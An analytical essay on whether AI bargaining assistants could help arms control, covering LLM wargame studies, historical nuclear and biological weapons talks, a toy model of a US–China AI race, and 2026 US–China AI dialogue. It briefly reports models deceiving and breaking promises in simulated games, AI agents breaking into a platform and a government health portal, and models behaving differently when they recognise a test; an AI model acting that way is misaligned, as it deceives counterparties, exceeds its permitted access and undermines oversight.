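In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The players had no nuclear options. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. Describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the models' decisions.

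That last result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to model a counterpart, since a prediction about Beijing or Washington depends partly on who is in charge. The result came from older models, and the models in Payne's games did form distinct views of their opponents. Claude described GPT-5.2 as a habitual bluffer, for example. But they formed these views after watching their opponents over repeated turns, and the opponents were other language models. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human experts work through the same scenarios, so their studies can't show whether newer models have come closer to expert judgement.

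Agreement with experts would be only a partial test, because American experts can misjudge China too. Researchers could instead ask models and experts to predict real government decisions made after the models' training data ends, such as a vote, a new export control or a response to an incident. They would then know whether the models or the experts understood each government better.

A model that plays a rival is also trying to win, while a mediator gains nothing by escalating and can ask each party in confidence what it wants. Claude's deception in Payne's games and Kimi-K2's broken promises are therefore weak evidence of how either would mediate. The MIT competition described earlier showed how differently agents running on a single model can behave when given different instructions. The errors in prediction are more relevant, because a delegate or a mediator may also have to judge whether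 Y would keep a deal, and could also rely too heavily on Y's past behaviour. Answers that change when someone repeats or translates the question are more relevant too.

An assistant should therefore give X a range of estimates of the chance that Y will cheat, rather than a single number. It could get this range by asking several models several times, in both English and Chinese. If the estimates ran from 25% to 50%, X would know that the case for the 75–70 deal depended on a question the assistant couldn't settle. The assistant could then look for terms that made the answer matter less. If better inspections gave X enough warning to keep 40 points instead of 20 when Y cheated, the deal would be worth signing as long as the chance of cheating was below 57%, which is above every estimate in the range.

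## Why did past arms control talks stall or fail?

The tests described so far put AI systems into invented negotiations. Real arms control talks provide different evidence about how useful a bargaining assistant might be, because historians can read many of the documents and check whether the negotiators lacked good terms. Usually the negotiators had good terms, and in two of the five cases here, a government rejected a complete written compromise.

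### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had about nine. That March an American government study, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, proposed that an international authority own or run every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, starting with the uranium mines. The report expressed doubt that inspectors alone could stop national programmes from cheating. Under its plan, a country that seized a mine or a plant would reveal its intentions at once.

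President Truman's delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a modified version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He added swift punishment for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and would work out controls separately. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

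The order of steps in each proposal left one side exposed. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs, trusting a later American government to give them up. The United States, under Gromyko's proposal, would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

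An AI assistant could have suggested smaller steps, with the United States dismantling a few bombs each time the authority took over a few mines. But American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb after dismantling the last one, while Soviet scientists had not yet made one work. The veto was an easier problem, because Baruch could have dropped his clause on it without losing much. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the original report, thought the clause added little, since punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were.

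The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. Historians can't be sure what Stalin would have accepted, but he had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945 and probably preferred a Soviet bomb to any treaty that would have prevented one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

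### The test ban, 1958–63

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in Geneva on 31 October 1958 on banning all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but small underground tests looked much like earthquakes. The Western governments therefore wanted to send teams to the sites of suspicious tremors, and negotiators spent much of the talks arguing over how many visits to allow each year.

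In the nuclear test ban talks of 1960, the United States wanted about 20 on-site inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. On 19 December 1962, Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three in a letter to President Kennedy. He expected Kennedy to accept because he believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned eight to ten. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven.

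The United States wanted seven inspections and the Soviet Union offered three, but compromise was difficult for both sides. Many American senators thought seven was already too few, and Khrushchev said he had struggled to persuade his own colleagues to allow three. The two sides had also not agreed on how the inspections would work, including how large an area a team could search. Khrushchev also expected the inspectors to spy. When the American envoy Averell Harriman denied this, Khrushchev replied, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese" (Fearon, 1998, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*).

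A neutral mediator that knew both sides' limits could have prevented the confusion over Dean's number. It might then have found that no number was acceptable to both sides, but learning that would still have saved time.

The governments avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. The treaty they initialled in Moscow on 25 July 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Fearon describes it as self-enforcing, because each side could easily tell if the other resumed atmospheric testing and could then resume its own. After years of deadlock over a full ban, the negotiators finished the partial one in less than two weeks.

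The 1963 partial test ban is a good example of changing a treaty's scope to avoid an obstacle, and an AI assistant might well have proposed it. But President Eisenhower had already suggested a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and the United States and Britain had presented a draft partial treaty in August 1962. Moscow turned down both. Khrushchev became more willing after the Cuban missile crisis and as his quarrel with China grew worse. The partial ban also achieved much less than a full one would have. Both superpowers carried out more underground tests after 1963 than tests of all kinds before it.

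### Why inspections are hard to agree on

Khrushchev's fear of spies is one side of the transparency-security trade-off, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main impediment to arms control. In their model, a deal that depends on inspections is possible only if the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating is no more than the inspected state could safely allow.

Detecting cheating takes more monitoring when weapons are small, quick to build or easy to mistake for civilian products. States can accept less monitoring if the inspected sites contain other secrets. If the sites contained none, the two states in the model could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat, because neither would lose any military advantage even under perfect monitoring.

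In Coe and Vaynman's account, the Washington and London naval treaties between the world wars needed no inspections because they limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. The same powers made no agreement on armies or aircraft. Factories could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers, so a limit would have required inspectors, and Britain did not want them to see how little war material it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have shown France that Britain's guarantee to defend it was worth little.

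In Iraq, proving disarmament meant putting the ruler's own safety at risk. Saddam Hussein had suspended his banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. They needed access to his palaces and to the security office that had hidden the programmes, but that office also guarded his life, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

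Coe and Vaynman describe in an appendix how talks in 1964 on freezing the number of missiles and bombers failed. The freeze needed inspections, which the Soviet Union refused and American officials privately didn't want either. SALT I, signed in 1972, had similar aims but relied on satellites, which had improved since 1964. Satellites could count launchers but not missiles, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines. A freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, whereas by 1972 it had largely caught up.

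The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The model also leaves out most of the haggling, because one state makes every offer and the other can only accept or reject it, so it can't be used to estimate how often talks fail because each side wants a larger share. The trade-off may be severe for AI too. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone" in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

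### Holding out for a better deal

Fearon accepts that monitoring problems prevented some arms control agreements in the 1950s, but he thinks disagreement over terms was the larger obstacle, because American leaders expected to get better terms by waiting.

In a June 1955 memo, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. This gave the United States bargaining power that he did not want "cheaply relinquished". Dulles supported Open Skies, a proposal to let each side fly over the other's territory, mainly to relieve public pressure for arms control while the United States pursued an arms race in which it was doing well.

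Fearon's model has two stages. The states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, each waiting for the other to give in. They then have to keep the deal despite the temptation to cheat. A state keeps it if

*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)],

where *z* is the yearly value of the deal to that state, *a* is the yearly gain from undetected cheating, and *c* is the yearly cost of going without cooperation. The rate at which the state discounts the future is *r*, and Δ is the time the other side takes to detect cheating and respond. Suppose the deal is worth 0.5 a year, cheating is worth 10 and a breakdown costs 1. A state that discounts the future at 10% a year will comply only if the other side would respond within about a year and a half. At 5%, it would comply even if a response took almost three years.

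Patience makes agreements easier to enforce, as political scientists had already argued. Fearon adds that patience also makes states bargain harder, because they will have to live with the terms for longer.

The earlier example can show this if the points are yearly values. X prefers the 90–60 package, Y prefers the 60–80 package, and X gets 55 without a treaty. Suppose X can accept Y's package now, or hold out for a year and accept it then if Y hasn't given in. Holding out costs X 5 points, the difference between 60 and 55. If the treaty would expire two years from now, winning the standoff would gain X 30 points in the one remaining year, so X should hold out if it thinks Y has more than a one in six chance of giving in. If the treaty would expire 21 years from now, winning would gain X 600 points, and a 1% chance would be enough. (This ignores discounting.)

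Both states can reason this way, which delays agreement. In one of Fearon's examples, two states that discount the future at 10% reach agreement within a year about 63% of the time. By the same formula, this falls to about 39% if they discount at 5%. These figures come from the slowest outcome the model allows.

An assistant might help more with this problem than with a lack of trust. Fearon limits states to two possible deals because he assumes that new offers are too difficult to make, perhaps because a leader has to win over ministries and interest groups each time. An assistant that could easily produce compromises, such as the 75–70 package, would weaken that assumption. Standard models with a full range of possible offers predict immediate agreement if each side also knows exactly what the other wants. But if each is unsure how much delay hurts the other, a state may still hold out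 to prove that it can withstand the delay. Fearon concludes that bargaining theory does not clearly predict how much delay would remain.

His model also gives a reason to be careful with lists of famous negotiations. Governments that expect that no agreement could be enforced will not negotiate seriously, or will sign something vague, so the serious talks that historians study are more likely to be ones where enforcement seemed possible. Five well-known cases may therefore lead readers to overestimate how much haggling hinders agreement and underestimate how much enforcement problems do.

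### Approval at home

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described leaders as playing two games at once, one with foreign governments and one with the people at home who must approve the result. He used the term "win-set" for all the deals that a country's domestic groups would approve. An agreement has to fall within both countries' win-sets.

Suppose X's legislature would reject any deal worth less than 70 points to X. This rules out the 60–80 package and strengthens X's position, since its negotiators can truthfully tell Y that the legislature would reject it. But if Y's ruling party also insists on at least 75 points for Y, no deal can satisfy both, even though each leader would have signed any of the three efficient packages.

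The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, SALT II, shows how arms control can stall even after years of successful bargaining. The treaty would have capped each superpower's long-range missile launchers and bombers at 2,400, and later at 2,250. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Vienna on 18 June 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. He needed a two-thirds majority there. Nineteen senators signed a letter setting out serious concerns, according to the State Department's history of the talks.

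In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the SALT II treaty, although the White House (1980) said he still believed that ratifying it was in the national interest. The Senate never voted on it.

The SALT II treaty might have failed even without the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Edward Rowny, a general who had worked on the negotiations, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny* that it had about 55 of the 67 Senate votes it needed. He opposed the treaty, so his recollection is not a reliable count. But a January 1980 press report in the CIA's online reading room shows that people in Washington already disagreed about whether the treaty had been failing before the invasion.

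Better terms might have won over some senators, perhaps by reducing the Soviet lead in very large missiles, but the Soviets would have wanted something in return, and no change to the terms could have made up for the invasion. Inspections mattered here too. Coe and Vaynman cite research that found the Senate debate centred on whether the United States could detect Soviet cheating.

Leaders can also bargain with their opponents at home. Kennedy won his military chiefs' support for the partial test ban treaty by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. *The Ratification Premium* (2018) argues that even presidents seen as doves can get around domestic constraints by making deals with other members of the elite. An AI assistant could search for these deals too, but a government would have to tell it which senators or generals to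 win over and what they wanted.

### The walk in the woods, 1982

By the early 1980s the Soviet Union was aiming SS-20 missiles, with three warheads each, at Western Europe. NATO planned to respond by deploying 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles from late 1983. When talks opened in Geneva in November 1981, the United States offered to cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of this type. The Soviet Union refused to trade existing missiles for planned ones and wanted to count British and French missiles too.

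On 16 July 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, went for a walk in the Jura mountains and worked out a compromise that neither government had authorised. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe, with 300 slow cruise missiles on the American launchers and 225 faster warheads on the Soviet ones. The United States would give up the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet targets within minutes. The Soviet Union would freeze its SS-20s in Asia at 90 launchers and stop insisting on counting British and French missiles. The two men presented the package to their capitals as a joint idea, so that neither government would have made an offer.

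The package traded concessions across several issues and let both governments deny responsibility for it, as designers of bargaining assistants hope their tools will do. Both governments rejected it. American officials objected that the United States would lose its fast missiles while the Soviet Union kept some of its own, and Reagan's directive NSDD 56, of 15 September, kept the Pershing II. Kvitsinsky brought back a refusal from Moscow the same month.

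Both governments had reasons to wait. Washington expected its bargaining position to improve once the new missiles were in Europe, while Moscow hoped that mass protests in Western Europe would stop the deployment without Soviet concessions. Searching longer for acceptable terms would not have removed either reason. Nitze and Kvitsinsky had also misjudged their own governments, despite knowing them far better than an AI delegate is likely to. NATO began deploying its missiles in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out.

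### Reykjavik, 1986

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. The American and Soviet records of their conversations show that they came close to a deal. They agreed in outline that each side would cut its long-range forces to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, and would keep only 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles, none of them in Europe. By the last afternoon they were discussing the abolition of all nuclear weapons.

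Gorbachev made any agreement depend on limits to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop a missile defence partly based in space. He wanted the United States to confine SDI research and testing to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused and offered instead to share the finished system, but Gorbachev didn't believe him, saying that the United States would not even share milking machines. This was a commitment problem, because nothing could bind a future president to give the Soviet Union the technology.

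The negotiators might still have saved part of the deal by replacing the word "laboratories" with a list of permitted tests, or by signing the less controversial parts separately. Gorbachev chose the second option in February 1987, when he stopped making a treaty on intermediate-range missiles depend on SDI. In 1989 his government dropped a similar condition for long-range weapons, and the START treaty of July 1991 used the Reykjavik limits of 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads.

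But the separate deals may not have been acceptable to Gorbachev in October 1986. He had deliberately linked the issues in the hope that large cuts would persuade Reagan to restrict SDI. In the following months, Soviet scientists, including Andrei Sakharov, argued that the Soviet Union could defeat a space-based defence cheaply and so had less to fear from it. A technical model that both sides trusted, like MIT's model of seabed mining, might have helped Gorbachev reach that view sooner, but the United States would have had to supply information about its most sensitive military research. Approval in the United States was also uncertain, because Reagan's willingness to give up ballistic missiles had alarmed his military chiefs and allies.

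### The INF Treaty, 1987

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, 2,692 missiles in all. Reagan had proposed most of these terms in 1981. By 1987, the Soviet Union had a different leader and American engineers had found a less revealing way to inspect a missile factory, but the negotiators had not found a better way to divide the missiles.

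Satellites could not reliably track these missiles because their launchers were mobile and could move at night. In the first round of talks, the United States demanded inspections at any time and place. American officials later realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to enter American factories and see stealth technology and radar. Coe and Vaynman note in their appendix that insiders nicknamed the American demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would even have let inspectors into a cereal plant. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections.

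The hardest problem was a Soviet factory that made both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had identical first stages. To tell them apart, American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the missile's closed canister and revealed little else about the SS-25. The Pentagon had asked Sandia National Laboratory for ideas in late 1983, and the laboratory built a full-scale demonstration site. Even after the treaty took effect, Soviet officials complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the agreed size.

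Soviet leaders had also begun to doubt their generals. At an August 1986 Politburo meeting on conventional forces, the military chief Sergei Akhromeyev warned that foreign inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him. They came to believe that inspections would embarrass the military without changing the balance of power.

The scanner and Gorbachev arrived at about the same time, so nobody can separate their effects. By 1987 Gorbachev was offering inspections that went further than the United States would accept, which suggests that the change of leader mattered more to Soviet consent than the scanner did. The scanner and the narrower inspections made the treaty safe enough for both sides to sign. An AI assistant could help people look for solutions like these, although the scanner took years of engineering as well as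 a good idea.

### The Biological Weapons Convention protocol, 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. In January 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations of relevant sites, routine visits and investigations of suspected violations. Their draft filled up with square brackets around disputed wording. On 30 March 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, circulated a complete compromise text of about 210 pages, which drew on his private consultations with governments.

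Tóth had done much of what a neutral mediator with a single negotiating text is supposed to do. But on 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the meeting in Geneva that the United States could not support the text and that more redrafting would not help. He argued that the protocol would fail to deter countries seeking biological weapons and would put American biodefence secrets and confidential business information at risk. If he was right, any monitoring strong enough to deter those countries would have exposed too much secret information, so no text could have worked.

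His objections were not just an excuse from a new administration that disliked treaties. Coe and Vaynman cite a history of the Soviet biological weapons programme by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who found that the United States was already resisting stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its own biodefence work. But President George W. Bush's government was unusually sceptical of arms control, and a different one might have kept negotiating. Many other governments thought the compromise was good enough to finish, though some still wanted changes.

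A confidential mediator might have learned much earlier that the United States would not accept any version of these inspections. The other members could then have spent those years on a narrower agreement, or on a protocol without the United States.

The answers in the last column are judgements, since nobody can run the talks again with better proposals.

| Case | Main obstacle | Would better search have helped? |
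|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Neither side would disarm or open up first, and Stalin wanted his own bomb | Very little; it could have removed the dispute over the veto |
| Test ban, 1958–63 | Inspections that the Soviet Union saw as spying | Partly; a narrower ban worked, but governments had known of the idea since 1959 |
| Walk in the woods, 1982 | Both capitals expected to do better by waiting | No; the negotiators had already found a compromise |
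| Reykjavik, 1986 | Missile defence, and promises about it that Gorbachev didn't believe | Perhaps; separate deals or a list of permitted tests might have saved part of the agreement |
| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | American fear that inspections would expose secrets without catching cheats | Not for the full protocol; it might have led governments to a narrower one sooner |

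## Is there a deal on frontier AI that the United States and China would both prefer to none?

A bargaining assistant can only find a deal if there is one that both governments prefer to no deal. In 1982 the United States and the Soviet Union both rejected the "walk in the woods" compromise on nuclear missiles in Europe because each expected to do better without it. Whether AI is a similar case depends on what the United States and China each expect from a race with no treaty. Outsiders can't observe those expectations directly, but a small model with invented numbers shows which of them matter most.

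### A race with invented numbers

Suppose the United States and China are racing to build AI far more capable than today's. Winning is worth 100 to a state and losing is worth 0. The race may instead end in a catastrophe, such as a war or the loss of human control over AI, which is worth -100 to each. If there is no catastrophe, the United States thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, and China thinks its own chance is 40%. Only one can win, so they can't both be right, but each acts on its own belief.

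If both put the risk of catastrophe at 5%, the United States expects 0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × 100 = 71 from racing, and China expects 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 100 = 33. These are their walk-away values. A deal that ended the race safely would leave a prize of 100 to divide, perhaps through shares in a joint project or different limits on computing power. But the two states would need at least 104 between them to accept, so the zone of possible agreement is empty.

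At a 10% risk, racing is worth only 62 to the United States and 26 to China, or 88 in total. Both countries would then prefer a deal that gives the United States between 62 and 74 of the total 100.

| Risk of catastrophe | Racing is worth to the US | Racing is worth to China | Total | Is there a zone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 76.4 | 37.2 | 113.6 | No |
| 5% | 71 | 33 | 104 | No |
| 10% | 62 | 26 | 88 | Yes |
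| 20% | 44 | 12 | 56 | Yes |

If the risk is *r*, racing is worth 80 − 180*r* to the United States and 40 − 140*r* to China. A deal becomes possible when the total falls below 100, which happens once *r* passes 6.25%. If both governments raised their estimates from 5% to 7%, a deal would go from impossible to possible, and nobody can measure the risk from advanced AI precisely enough to say which estimate is right.

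### What the result depends on

The zone is empty at 5% only because the two states are jointly overconfident. If they agreed that their chances were 80% and 20%, any risk at all would make some deal better than racing. Let *s* be the sum of each side's estimate of its own chances, which is 1.2 here. The zone opens when

*r* > (*s* − 1) / (*s* + 2).

If *s* were 1.4, the risk would have to exceed about 12%.

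Better information about who is ahead could bring the two estimates together, but much of it is secret and the public evidence is mixed. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the top Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with 15% earlier in the year. But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in the AI talks, said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese official looking at benchmarks and an American official looking at chips could both feel confident. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, describes something close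 to the situation in the model. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, he thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

The two states may also disagree about the risk. If China saw no risk, racing would be worth 40 to it, and a deal acceptable to both would exist only if the United States put the risk above about 11%. Suppose the American estimate was 15%, which makes racing worth 53 to the United States. A deal would then have to give China between 40 and 47 of the prize. If China shared the 15% estimate, it would settle for as little as 19. A state that seems less worried can therefore get better terms, so both governments have a reason to sound less worried than they are.

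Dividing the prize is also difficult. The United States would accept an equal split only if it put the risk above about 17%, so it would refuse one at a 10% risk. The same compute cap for both countries might look fair but still fail because it would remove the American lead. A cap that preserved the lead would leave China with at most 38, and Beijing would have to defend a treaty that kept China in second place. Washington could offer chips in return, but they would also improve China's chances if the treaty broke down.

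The model assumes that a safe deal preserves the full 100. If waiting for safer methods reduced the benefits of advanced AI by a fifth, the states would have only 80 to divide, and a deal would be possible only if the risk exceeded 12.5%.

It also assumes that nobody cheats. Suppose that at a 10% risk the states split the gain from a deal evenly, which leaves the United States with 68. If China secretly kept racing, the United States might end up with nothing, so the deal is better than racing only if Washington puts the chance of cheating below about 9%. At a 20% risk, an even split leaves the United States with 66 instead of the 44 it expects from racing, so it could tolerate up to a one-in-three chance of cheating. Governments that fear a catastrophe more can therefore accept weaker inspections.

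### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. None of the meetings produced a limit on what either country may build.

The first AI dialogue between China and the United States took place in September during a round of economic and trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). At the Washington summit later that month, the two leaders agreed to continue the dialogue and to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the Chinese foreign ministry's words, as quoted in an AFP report in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

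The White House described the same results but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said both leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese text uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

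Bessent described the American aims in a November speech. He said the two countries were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). AFP quotes him as also expecting to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Sharing testing practices would not by itself require either government to limit how capable a model may be.

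On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules. The new rule aimed to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips by renting computing power from data centres in other countries, which earlier US restrictions had allowed, CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* reported. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Four days before the rule, a China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), had accused the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports.

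In the model, export controls can both improve American terms and make a deal less likely. Suppose new controls raise the American estimate of winning from 80% to 85%. If China also thinks they help the United States and lowers its estimate from 40% to 35%, the bargaining zone at a 10% risk stays 12 points wide, but the least the United States will accept rises from 62 to 66.5. If China instead expects its own chip industry to make up the difference and keeps its estimate at 40%, the zone shrinks to 7.5 points.

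After the meeting on 19 November, Trump told NBC that "at least minimum guardrails" would be good but that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

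This second agreement appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as translated in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That could refer to weapons or to AI in general. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech news site Centrum.cz.

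Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more operations, but it could mean either that a commander approves a whole campaign once or that someone confirms every strike. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. A bargaining assistant could help by drafting several definitions and asking each government in confidence which ones it would accept.

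The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. By early December, neither appeared to have announced that the round had taken place. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they still had to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

### Refusals to slow down

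In September the heads of several American AI companies called for slower progress at the frontier. China's foreign ministry replied that Beijing saw no reason for a pause, according to *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The title of a China Daily opinion article, *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026), expresses a similar view. In December, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Chinese AI experts also rejected the calls and wanted innovation to continue alongside safety measures and global cooperation.

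Chinese officials worry about AI, though partly about different dangers. In mid-September the minister of state security published an essay listing six main risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). A government can take that risk seriously and still see no reason to stop training larger models, since censorship and tighter control over companies may seem like better remedies. Eric Xu of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, says that Chinese laboratories cannot yet perceive the risks that American ones report, and that they should build faster (Stan 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). If Beijing agrees with him, its estimate of *r* is low and may rise only when Chinese models become more capable.

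In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called superintelligence "almost completely good" but added that it needed watching.

These refusals are weaker evidence against a treaty than they seem. A state could reasonably refuse to slow down alone and still want a limit that bound both sides. Suppose the risk is 10%, and slowing down alone would cut it to 8% but also cut the United States' chance of winning from 80% to 50%. Its expected value would fall from 62 to 38, so it would refuse, even though a mutual deal could give it up to 74. The Chinese statements mostly answered Americans who wanted everyone to slow down, rather than a specific treaty offer with inspections and something in return. Trump's words are harder to explain this way, because he rejected international rules as such.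 Both governments may also be hiding some of their concern to bargain better.

American policy could change too. VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that Democrats in the new Congress also intend to push for stricter chip controls. The same legislators might therefore make the United States more willing to limit AI but less willing to offer China the chips that could persuade it to accept a deal.

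### Deals that leave the race alone

An incident channel or an exchange of testing methods lets each state keep building the most capable AI it can, unlike a cap on training compute or a pause. In the model, if better communication cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4%, racing would be worth 72.8 to the United States instead of 71, and 34.4 to China instead of 33. Both would gain without having to divide anything, even though at that level of risk they could not agree to end the race.

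Several American experts see room only for this narrower kind of agreement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. At a Brookings event in October, someone asked James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. "The short answer is no," he said, explaining that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations require.

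These forecasts describe what the present governments would accept, and McGuire and Lewis base their views partly on beliefs that could change. If a serious accident convinced both governments that the risk was 20%, the bargaining zone in the model would be 44 points wide. The forecasts are still probably right for the next year or two, given what both governments have said and how little time they have spent on anything beyond incidents.

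Even an agreement on AI incidents needs a lot of drafting. Experts have in mind recent cases involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If American agents got into Chinese infrastructure in the same way, Washington would have to convince Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack.

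Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first need its own rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Triolo named an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country as a likely trigger. Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks and would involve the two leaders quickly if an incident affected control of nuclear weapons.

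These proposals leave many combinations of trigger, deadline and recipient to choose from, and the two states' interests overlap on most of them, so an assistant might work well here. But the governments may not need one to begin. Chan suggests starting with "selective sharing", in which they discuss incidents that are already public and put off the detailed rules. That would be quicker, but an informal practice would not entitle either government to hear about incidents that embarrass the other.

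Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace favours technical exchanges on how to test for a loss of control, including in models that behave differently when they recognise a test. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A rule that only required developers to run certain tests and publish the results would not restrict the race between the two countries. If a dangerous result also blocked the release, the rule would limit capability, and the governments would be back to arguing over which of them loses more.

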